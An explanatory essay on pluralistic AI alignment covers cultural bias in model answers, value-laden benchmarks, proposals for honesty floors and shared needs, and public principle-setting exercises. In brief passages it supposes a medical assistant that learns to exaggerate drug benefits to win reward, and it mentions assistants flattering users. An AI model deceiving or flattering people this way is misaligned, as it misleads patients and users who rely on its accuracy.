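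Raters can also choose against their own stated wishes. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 conversations from the same dataset and found 12 answers that made factual claims, 9 of which contained at least one error. In two cases the user picked the answer with the most mistakes. Another user regarded correct answers about COVID vaccine safety as propaganda.

People disagreed on some questions. Of those who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not. Of those who mentioned limits on what a system will say, 65% wanted them and 23% did not. Whether AI should seem human would matter a great deal to the lonely woman, who might want her chatbot to sound like a friend or might find that creepy.

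Two people who coded the same answers for this study agreed only moderately. The sample included just one African country and two in South America, so even a study of how much people's wishes differ provides little evidence about most of the world.

### Whose opinions models reflect now

Two other projects from 2023 compared models with people around the world. At Anthropic, Durmus and colleagues combined 353 questions from the World Values Survey with 2,203 from the Pew Research Center. Atari and colleagues collected 1,000 answers to each survey question from GPT-3.5 and compared them with answers from people in 65 nations. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes both designs, and Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) summarise the results in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*. GPT-3.5 most resembled people from WEIRD societies. Durmus and colleagues found that gaps remained even when they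 told a model to answer as someone from a particular country.

There is little sign that the bias has shrunk since. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) measured how far models' survey answers were from those of people in six countries when the prompt mentioned no country. A lower number means a closer match:

| Country | Distance from GPT-4 | Distance from GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 195 | 87 |
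| France | 100 | 205 |
| India | 95 | 187 |
| Iran | 89 | 202 |
| China | 121 | 237 |
| Japan | 111 | 255 |

On this survey, GPT-4's answers were furthest from those of Americans, while GPT-5's were much closer to Americans' answers than to any other group's. GPT-5 was also harder to steer toward another country's answers. Asking GPT-4 to answer as an average person from Japan cut its distance from Japanese answers from 111 to 74, but the same request cut GPT-5's distance only from 255 to 253. When GPT-5 answered as a French person, its distance from French answers fell to 159, but it was even closer to American answers, at 75.

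Nguyen and Ahmad tested 12 models, mostly older or smaller ones, to place them on a map of cultural values built from surveys in 88 countries. One axis runs from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. Two models refused to answer too many of the questions to be placed. The other ten, four of them Chinese, all landed in the self-expression half, where Western countries cluster.

The exact positions are unreliable. A change in the tone of the prompt, from neutral to friendly or combative, moved one model by 2.4 units, about as far as some countries are from each other. To check whether such noise drowned out the differences between models, Nguyen and Ahmad calculated a ratio for each model and question:

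noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeats + variation between wordings) / variation between models

The ratio exceeded 1 in 42% of cases. This is a good reason to distrust claims that one model is more Western than another. It is weaker evidence against a lean that all the models share, because a shared lean makes the variation between models small, which is enough to make the ratio high. Rankings were more stable in *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), where changing the role, topic or language shifted scores by more than 20% of the scale but largely preserved the order of the 20 models.

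Models seem to contain more information about other countries than their answers reflect. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared models' answers with documented behaviour in 75 countries. When Llama, Gemma and Qwen models answered freely, they matched that behaviour 22 to 26 percentage points more often for five English-speaking countries than for the other 70. When they picked the right option from a list, the gap was at most 11 points, and it disappeared for Gemma. An Indonesian user can therefore get a suitable answer, but she may have to explain circumstances that an Australian could leave out.

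The same lean appears in personal advice. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten dilemmas about matters such as arranged marriage and duty to parents, for users from ten countries. Two other models scored the advice from 1, for putting the group first, to 5, for putting the individual first. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than answers to related questions in the World Values Survey, and the gap in Nigeria was 1.85 points.

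The average gap is hard to interpret because a score of 3 for a piece of advice may not mean the same as a 3 for a nation's view of divorce. The gap also varied between countries, which is more informative because advice that followed local opinion would have shown a similar gap everywhere.

Some of the lean may come from the principles that companies write for their models. Jeripity Venkata points out that Claude's principles encourage personal autonomy. But GPT-5.4 had a gap of 0.92 and Claude one of 0.89, so a document that only Anthropic uses is unlikely to be the main cause. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale criticize Anthropic's 2023 principles for dealing with other cultures through instructions such as choosing the answer least likely to offend a non-Western audience. That rule might prevent some insults, but it still treats most of humanity as an audience while people elsewhere decide what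 a good answer is.

### Two standards of flourishing

People who design benchmarks have a similar power, and in one case it can be measured. Gloo, the company behind the Flourishing AI Benchmark, later revised its questions and wrote a second set of marking instructions. Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026) marked 20 models both ways in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*. They kept the same 807 questions and method of adding up points, and changed only the judge, from a model applying a general idea of flourishing to one playing a Christian expert.

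In one question, a woman is struggling to forgive a close friend who hurt her deeply. A typical answer says that forgiveness can help her heal, and suggests keeping a journal, seeing a therapist and taking time. The general judge rates this answer highly. The Christian judge marks it down for treating forgiveness as a way to feel better, and gives a higher rating to an answer that quotes the Bible on forgiving as God forgives and suggests prayer and perhaps talking to a pastor. Both answers encourage her to forgive and acknowledge that she need not make up with her friend straight away.

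Every model lost points under the Christian standard. The average fell from 78 to 61, with the largest drop in faith, from 79 to 48, and the smallest in health, from 80 to 75. The order of the models changed too:

| Model | General standard | Christian standard |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 85 | 63 |
| GPT-5 | 84 | 67 |
| OpenAI o3 | 84 | 67 |
| Qwen3 235B | 83 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79 | 60 |

Grok 4 tied for first place under the general standard, while Qwen3 ranked first under the Christian one. Scores depend on the questions as well as the judge. o3 scored 72 on the original version of the general benchmark, so the same model has received scores of 72, 84 and 67 for its contribution to human flourishing.

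Skytland and colleagues conclude that models default to "procedural secularism", meaning that models avoid religious commitments, put individual autonomy first and discuss moral questions in the language of therapy. The forgiveness example and the individualist advice on marriage and family support this conclusion. But the 17-point drop doesn't show a particular bias against Christians. An answer written for a stranger of unknown religion would lose points under the rules of almost any tradition, and a Muslim judge might well object to an answer that drew on the letters of St Paul. It would be fairer to tell a model the user's religion and then see how well it helped her on her own terms. The researchers note that models can already give religious answers when asked.

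The comparison casts more doubt on the idea that the general standard is neutral. That standard rewards the therapist's answer, so a developer who trained a model to score well on it would strengthen one view of forgiveness. Many people share that view, but a user who never chose it would receive it as ordinary good advice.

### The trouble with matching a culture

Developers would have difficulty removing the bias by matching each user to her country's average values, partly because people within a country disagree so much. Fischer and Schwartz found this for most basic values, and it also holds for the morals people draw from stories. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) gave people in 14 language groups the same 14 plot summaries, collected 588 morals, and used software to score how similar the morals were in meaning. Morals by people with different languages had an average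 similarity of 0.42, and a shared language raised this by only 0.011. The software may miss subtle differences, but a reader's language was evidently a poor guide to the lesson she would draw. Morals written by AI models varied less across languages than people's did, so models can underrepresent the variety in human opinion even where national differences are small.

Broader cultural labels may be worse. *Clash of Languages* (2026) measured how models' political leanings shift with the language of the prompt, and tested whether the shifts follow Samuel Huntington's division of the world into civilisations such as Western, Islamic and Hindu. The median match over 330 versions of the analysis was 0.03, on an index where 0 is the match expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. The comparison was small, but it gives developers no support for sorting users by civilisation.

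Models given a group label can also answer with stereotypes of that group. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes an experiment that compared the answers of 3,200 people from 16 identity groups with those of models told to speak as members of each group. The researchers who ran it warned that models can misrepresent such groups and understate the differences within them. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) reports the same tendency in simulated answers to the European Social Survey.

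Japan may be another example. Japanese respondents gave the most individualist survey answers of the ten countries in the advice study, yet the models' advice to Japanese users was 0.43 points more group-minded than those answers. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to old stereotypes of a dutiful, hierarchical society. That is possible, but a model that gave everyone the same moderate advice would also score as too group-minded in the most individualist country. The result is therefore weaker evidence of stereotyping than it looks.

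Even an accurate picture of local opinion could be a bad guide. Among the ten dilemmas, the models' advice differed most from local values on a woman's career after marriage. Suppose an engineer in India asks a chatbot what to do because her husband's family wants her to resign. On the survey question about gender roles, Indian answers came to 2.08 on the five-point scale, well towards the traditional end. A system that matched this figure would lean towards telling her to give up her job, and an audit would record that its cultural bias had fallen. Yet its advice would be based partly on the opinions of people like her in-laws, and possibly not on hers at all.

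The individualist answer could also be wrong for her. If she shares her family's view and would be glad to stay at home, a chatbot that tells her to put her career first imposes a stranger's values on her. It could ask whether she feels forced to resign, and tell her what work she could return to later. The chatbot can infer some of the pressures she might face from her country, but only she can tell it whether she wants to resign.

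## Shared needs as a floor, with other values left open

A developer could set a few standards for all users and leave the rest to individuals and communities, instead of applying one full set of standards to everyone or a separate set to each country. This is one kind of pluralistic alignment, which means designing AI systems to serve people with differing values without averaging those values into one standard.

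Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot: "My mother is eighty and can't manage alone any more. Should she move in with me?" Societies disagree about what children owe their parents, but the mother needs food, medicine and company wherever she lives.

### Three forms of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways for a model to deal with disagreement. Under Overton pluralism, the model presents every reasonable answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable. Under steerable pluralism, the model faithfully follows a chosen perspective. Under distributional pluralism, it gives each answer as often as people in some population would.

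Suppose 50% of people in the daughter's country would have the mother move in, 30% would pay a carer to visit her, and 20% would choose a care home.

| Form | Reply to the daughter | Who might want it |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Sets out all three options and the reasons people give for each | Someone who hasn't made up her mind |
| Steerable | Helps her plan the move, if she says that children should look after their parents at home | Someone who knows what she values |
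| Distributional | Recommends moving in 50% of the time, a visiting carer 30% of the time and a care home 20% of the time | A planner estimating demand for care homes |

Distributional pluralism makes for strange advice, because what the daughter hears depends on chance. It is better suited to simulating a population, where the aim is:

chance that the model gives an answer ≈ share of the population that gives it

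A model can match a population's overall preferences exactly and still misjudge the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two groups of equal size, one in which 80% of people prefer a certain option and one in which 20% do. A model that swapped these figures would still correctly predict 50% overall, but it would be wrong about each group by 60 percentage points.

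Overton pluralism fits the daughter's question better, but someone has to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. If 5% of people think the old should fend for themselves, a developer has to decide whether 5% is significant. A high threshold removes the views of minorities. A low one makes fringe views look respectable, though telling the daughter how much support each option has would help with that.

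Steering avoids this difficulty if a user states her values, but if she says only that she is Korean, the model may infer her values from a stereotype. Developers also have to decide which perspectives a model may adopt.

Researchers have studied the three forms of pluralism unevenly. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works public by October 2026, of which only 29 specified both a form of pluralism and a real group of people to compare the model with. They found 18 cases of distributional pluralism, 16 of steerable pluralism and 4 of Overton pluralism, counting some works more than once. None of the Overton cases covered separate countries or social groups, so there is little evidence on whether the options a model presents as reasonable are the ones that people in, say, Indonesia would recognise.

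Ordinary alignment training may also reduce the variety of a model's answers. Sorensen and colleagues compared several models' answers to opinion questions with those of real respondents, measuring the distance between the two distributions, where 0 means identical. For the small model Gemma, training raised the distance from Japanese respondents from 0.33 to 0.51, and from American ones from 0.36 to 0.52. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers can train for variety. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to offer several perspectives, whereas an earlier system needed a separate model for each community and another to merge their answers.

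All three forms need a limit. Sorensen and colleagues allow for restrictions from above, such as safety rules, but their definitions don't specify what these should be. Two proposals from 2026 are attempts to specify them further.

### Flourishing on the user's terms

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that preventing harm is only half of alignment, because an assistant can obey every safety rule and still flatter its users or leave them no wiser. The paper compares a good assistant to a doctor, who promotes health as well as preventing disease but leaves the final choice to the patient. Several of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity.

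To avoid paternalism, they want flourishing to be "user-authored". The daughter could ask for an assistant that reminds her of her long-term aims when she is tired and angry, or for one that simply answers her questions. Either would be legitimate because she chose it. They oppose a company defining her higher goals for her and then steering her towards them.

Under the proposal, authority over AI systems would also be "polycentric", with many bodies overseeing them and none controlling them all. Companies would supply adaptable models, and charities, professional bodies or local communities would add their own values. A parent might buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity, for example. Groups would be free to modify a shared system or stop using it.

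The case for leaving other values open is that people understand what makes a good life in their own community better than outsiders do. A company in San Francisco knows little about what makes a good old age in a village in Kerala. If each group can adapt the system, they also don't have to fight over whose values a single model will have.

However, the person who chooses the values may not be the one who lives with them. In the homeschooling example, the parent decides what the child is taught. Suppose a religious community adopts an assistant that tells unmarried daughters to stay at home and nurse their parents. The community's freedom to leave the standard system does not help a daughter who wants to leave the community.

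Laukkonen and colleagues suggest values that organisations could hold in common because they recur in many cultures: safety of body and mind, relationships, agency, making sense of one's life, and taking part in a moral community. These are close to a list of needs. But they concede that not everyone accepts even these values, and that some traditions rank them below stability or authority. Where values conflict outright, they say, designing AI involves an unavoidable moral choice. Users can therefore define flourishing for themselves only within limits that someone else has set.

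### A floor of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness

Kazeev and Phan (2026) think, in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, that pluralistic alignment is dangerous as a main goal because many widely held values are bad. About 30% of adults worldwide believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. In Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt, roughly nine in ten people say that getting a job through personal connections is common. Kazeev and Phan accept that using connections is a rational response to corrupt institutions, but an AI system that helped everyone do it would help keep those institutions corrupt.

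One proposal is a "non-negotiable floor" for all AI systems. A system should aim at competence, meaning that it solves the user's problem, but only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful. Accuracy, honesty and lawfulness are constraints, so a system can't trade them away for a better result.

Whether honesty is a constraint or one good among several matters for any system that aims at people's well-being. Suppose developers reward an AI medical assistant when patients recover. It may learn that exaggerating a drug's benefits makes patients more likely to take it. If honesty were one good among several, a large enough gain in health would justify the lie, whereas a constraint would rule it out whatever the gain. Training a system to satisfy psychological needs would create the same incentive, since a lie can make someone feel capable or loved.

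Above the floor, Kazeev and Phan want a lot of variation. Language, manners and other conventions should fit the user, and so should advice on matters where people differ and no outside test shows that one side is right. One of their examples is reliance on family in old age, where advice that ignored a culture's expectations would be "incompetent, not principled". Their assistant could therefore help the daughter with any of the three options. But if her relatives believed dementia was contagious, it would have to tell her they were wrong.

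Critics may say that this floor is Western. Kazeev and Phan grant that any defence of it comes from some tradition, but they reply that each part is judged by something other than opinion: accuracy by the facts, competence by results, honesty by what the system itself represents as true, and lawfulness by whether officials apply rules predictably. This is a good reply for accuracy, since whether a drug lowers blood pressure doesn't depend on who is asking.

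A more serious problem is that the floor sets rules for the AI system's conduct but few for its effects on people. Hitting one's own child is legal in over 130 jurisdictions, where an assistant could give a parent accurate, honest and lawful advice on how to do it. Kazeev and Phan judge competence by the user's goal, so if the parent wants the child to obey by bedtime, the advice might even count as competent. They believe that their commitments would keep AI from endorsing domestic violence or caste segregation, but this seems to require a further premise, that AI systems shouldn't help to cause serious harm. They do mention keeping safety limits on lawful but harmful answers, but those limits have to come from outside the four parts of the floor.

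Doyal and Gough's harm-based account of needs could supply the shared needs for a floor, since a child's need for safety doesn't depend on what the parents believe. This floor would apply alongside the floor of honest conduct. If a mother needed care, for example, it would leave open the choice between her daughter's home, a visiting carer and a care home, provided that the mother was fed, safe and not abandoned, and that the daughter didn't wreck her own health.

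### When a community rejects part of the floor

Suppose a village's custom is for the youngest daughter to give up marriage and paid work to look after her parents. The village association asks the developer for an assistant for its members that tells the youngest daughter to follow this custom.

Kazeev and Phan's floor would probably allow this, as long as the assistant didn't pretend the law required it or lie about the alternatives. The dispute is between family duty and independence, and no outside test settles it. Laukkonen and colleagues would probably object, because agency is among the values they want to protect. So their proposal, which puts more emphasis on community choice, may restrict this community more than Kazeev and Phan's non-negotiable floor. Under self-determination theory, the answer would depend on whether the daughter accepts the duty willingly or feels forced.

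The association could reply that nobody asked its members whether autonomy should count as a shared need. It might say that outsiders have classed a daughter's freedom as a need but the care her parents expect from her as a custom. The international evidence weakens this complaint, because people who feel they act willingly tend to do better in nearly every country studied. But this evidence is about what benefits the daughter, and it doesn't give a foreign company authority over the village.

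The developer could refuse, comply, or let the assistant explain the custom sympathetically while also telling any daughter who asks what else she could do. The last option seems best because the association can still teach its view, and a daughter whom the custom would burden can learn about her alternatives. This option isn't neutral, since it overrides the wishes of any association that wants to keep daughters from hearing about alternatives.

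When a government rejects part of the floor, a company has less room to compromise. Laukkonen and colleagues note that Chinese law requires generative AI to align with "core socialist values". Kazeev and Phan distinguish laws that require silence from laws that require falsehood. A company can obey the first kind by omitting as little as possible and disclosing the omission where it legally can. Under the second kind, no lawful answer meets the floor, so the company must either break its own rule or leave the market. Keeping the floor therefore depends on the company's willingness to lose customers, even if it calls the floor non-negotiable.

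### Norms that people negotiate

On one view, the people affected should set the floor. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow norms that stakeholders have negotiated for each role, much as drivers share the rules of the road. People who could never agree on one scale for ranking all outcomes may still agree on how a care adviser should behave. They also don't have to be selfless, because each of them benefits when the others follow the rules.

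An agreement can be unfair if some people have no power to refuse it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss two tests of fairness: whether everyone gains compared with a fair starting position, and whether the norms can be justified to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. They lean towards the second. People with a special stake might also get more say. In the paper's example, most users would like a model that can reproduce copyrighted stories, but the copyright holders could have a veto.

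They offer several responses if people can't agree. A system could follow the norms that people would have agreed on if they had negotiated. When one group's use of AI hardly affects anyone else, each group could have its own system, so two families with opposite views about care homes could use different assistants. Separate systems don't help within one family, where the mother, the daughter and a brother who lives abroad all have to live with the same decision. When one group's use does affect others, the parties may at least settle on minimal safety standards.

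*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) develops the idea of hypothetical agreement. Working out what everyone would accept takes a lot of computation, so a system would use approximations that need less computation when time is short. The proposal assumes that agreements should aim at mutual benefit, measured by people's preferences or welfare, so the old dispute about what benefits people still applies to this procedure.

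Kazeev and Phan object that negotiators with bad values will agree on bad norms, and that the procedure will make those norms look legitimate. In the village, the fathers and brothers might negotiate in good faith and outvote the daughters. The fairness tests are meant to prevent this, but someone has to apply them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues made a philosophical case for the procedure but ran no negotiation, so nobody has yet seen how it would work in practice.

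### Asking the public for principles

Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project ran a public process and trained a model on the result. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults who had heard of generative AI and who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. On the website Polis, participants voted on rules for a chatbot and, after at least 30 votes, could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements, and moderators kept 275 after removing duplicates, nonsense and abuse.

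To choose among these, the researchers didn't simply count votes. Software sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted, and each statement got a score:

consensus = share of group 1 that agrees × share of group 2 that agrees

Suppose two thirds of participants are in group 1 and the rest are in group 2. If 95% of group 1 and 50% of group 2 agree with a statement, 80% of all participants agree with it, but its score is only 0.48. The cut-off was about 0.72, which a statement could reach if about 85% of each group agreed with it. The researchers chose that cut-off so that the public's list would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own list at the time.

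*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That is a little harsh, because the score protects a large minority, though it does much less for a small one. The smaller of the two groups had 386 members. If 20 of them belonged to a religious minority and all 20 rejected a statement that everyone else in the group accepted, the group's agreement would fall by only about five percentage points.

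About half of the ideas in the public list also appeared in Anthropic's. The public emphasized objectivity, clear answers and adapting to people with disabilities more than Anthropic did. Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in which list was used. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine areas tested, including disability, and did equally well in language and mathematics. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence, while the other declined to answer.

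On opinion questions, the publicly guided model matched Americans' views slightly less closely than the other model did, by two to three percentage points for every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often refused to take sides, as the public had asked. The model that best matches a population's opinions may therefore not be the one that the population would choose.

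The researchers had no direct measure of how well the model followed its principles, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. It can't work out how bluntly to describe the mother's decline from one principle favouring objectivity and another favouring flexibility towards disabled people. The results also reflect the wishes of people in only one country.

OpenAI carried out a broader exercise in 2025. According to Laukkonen and colleagues, it surveyed more than a thousand people worldwide, compared their views with its Model Spec, and changed parts of the document where the two differed. It rejected some requests, such as custom political content and erotica, because of the risks. Those refusals may have been wise, but they also show that the public's role was advisory. Laukkonen and colleagues report changes to the document, but a survey of this kind doesn't show whether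 anyone's conversations with ChatGPT improved.

### The moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, consider public principles like these too vague. A vote for "The AI should always do the right thing", for example, gives a developer little guidance. They also reject averaging, because it favours the middle of public opinion over people who have learned something that others haven't.

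Their method starts with a specific request for advice. A chatbot interviews each participant about real choices they have made and asks what they paid attention to. It ignores merely practical criteria. For someone choosing a restaurant to catch up with an old friend, whether it is open is a practical criterion, while whether it is quiet enough for an intimate talk reflects a value. The chatbot writes the result on a "values card", and participants then judge which of two cards is wiser for the situation.

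Card B counts as "wiser" than card A if someone who learns to choose by B no longer needs A, because B makes clear what mattered about A or balances it with something else. In the daughter's case, card A might be about keeping an old person safe, and card B about finding help that keeps her safe and leaves her in charge of her own day. If many participants judge that moving from A to B is a gain in wisdom, the method draws an arrow from A to B. These arrows form the moral graph, and a model would use the cards they lead to.

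Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive requests, including one about abortion. About 89% felt the process represented them well, and the same share thought the final graph was fair even if others hadn't voted their own value the wisest. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked highest, although nobody had labelled these women experts. The team left training a model on the results to future work.

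Those approval ratings are high for such a topic, perhaps partly because the method changes the subject. When a participant says that abortion is murder, the chatbot asks about choices she has made herself. The resulting card may describe how she supports a frightened friend, which people on both sides can admire, but it leaves out her original claim about what nobody may do. Participants from one country may also share ideas of what counts as wisdom. In a society where old people expect their children to take over decisions, many might consider card B less wise than card A.

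### What the companies' principles leave open

OpenAI, in its Model Spec, and Anthropic, in its constitution for Claude, both ask models to benefit users while leaving most decisions to them. Laukkonen and colleagues add that the Model Spec has included instructions to love humanity, be curious and be warm since December 2025. They describe the constitution as relying more on ethical reasoning than on prohibitions.

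So both documents already go beyond preventing harm. Laukkonen and colleagues think later versions should also settle which parts of well-being a model should support, which traditions should shape its ideas of virtue and meaning, and how it should balance conflicting views of the good life. These gaps matter in the daughter's case. A warm assistant that respects her judgement can help her think the decision through. But her mother isn't the user, so if the daughter asks how to talk her mother into selling her flat, respecting the daughter's judgement doesn't settle how much her mother's wish to stay should count.

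### What a list of needs adds

None of the public exercises asked participants to start from a theory of motivation, and most of what they produced doesn't require one. People can agree that a chatbot should be honest and clear even if they have no view on how many psychological needs there are.

A list of needs is most useful for people who can't take part in choosing an AI's values. A mother with dementia can't vote on Polis, tell an interviewer about her choices or negotiate effectively. Young children can't either, and people in countries where no one ran a survey had no chance to. A procedure that counts only participants may overlook them, while a list of needs gives a developer a reason to ask what would happen to them. It could also help define the fair starting position that negotiated norms require. A daughter who will lose her home if she says no can't bargain freely, and a rule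 that everyone's basic needs must be secure first would explain why.

Needs could also help developers check results. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest measuring short-term changes in users' autonomy, competence and relatedness as early signs of how they will do later. Chatbot trials so far give only weak support for such forecasts. Still, a developer who adopted the public's principles and then found that users felt more isolated would have reason to reopen the discussion.

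A list of shared needs doesn't give anyone the right to impose it. Psychologists chose the three needs of self-determination theory, and the village association has no more reason to obey psychologists than to obey a company. A developer could reduce this problem by limiting the floor to harms that nearly everyone recognises, such as hunger, violence and being held against one's will, and by publishing it so that people can challenge it. The assistant would then use relatedness and competence to decide what to ask about, but not as grounds for refusing a request.

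Researchers could test whether a list of needs improves the public procedures by giving a short one to half of a panel before it writes principles for a care adviser, and giving the other half nothing. People who receive care, and relatives of those who can't answer, could then judge the resulting advice without knowing which half it came from. If they saw no difference, developers could leave the theory out.
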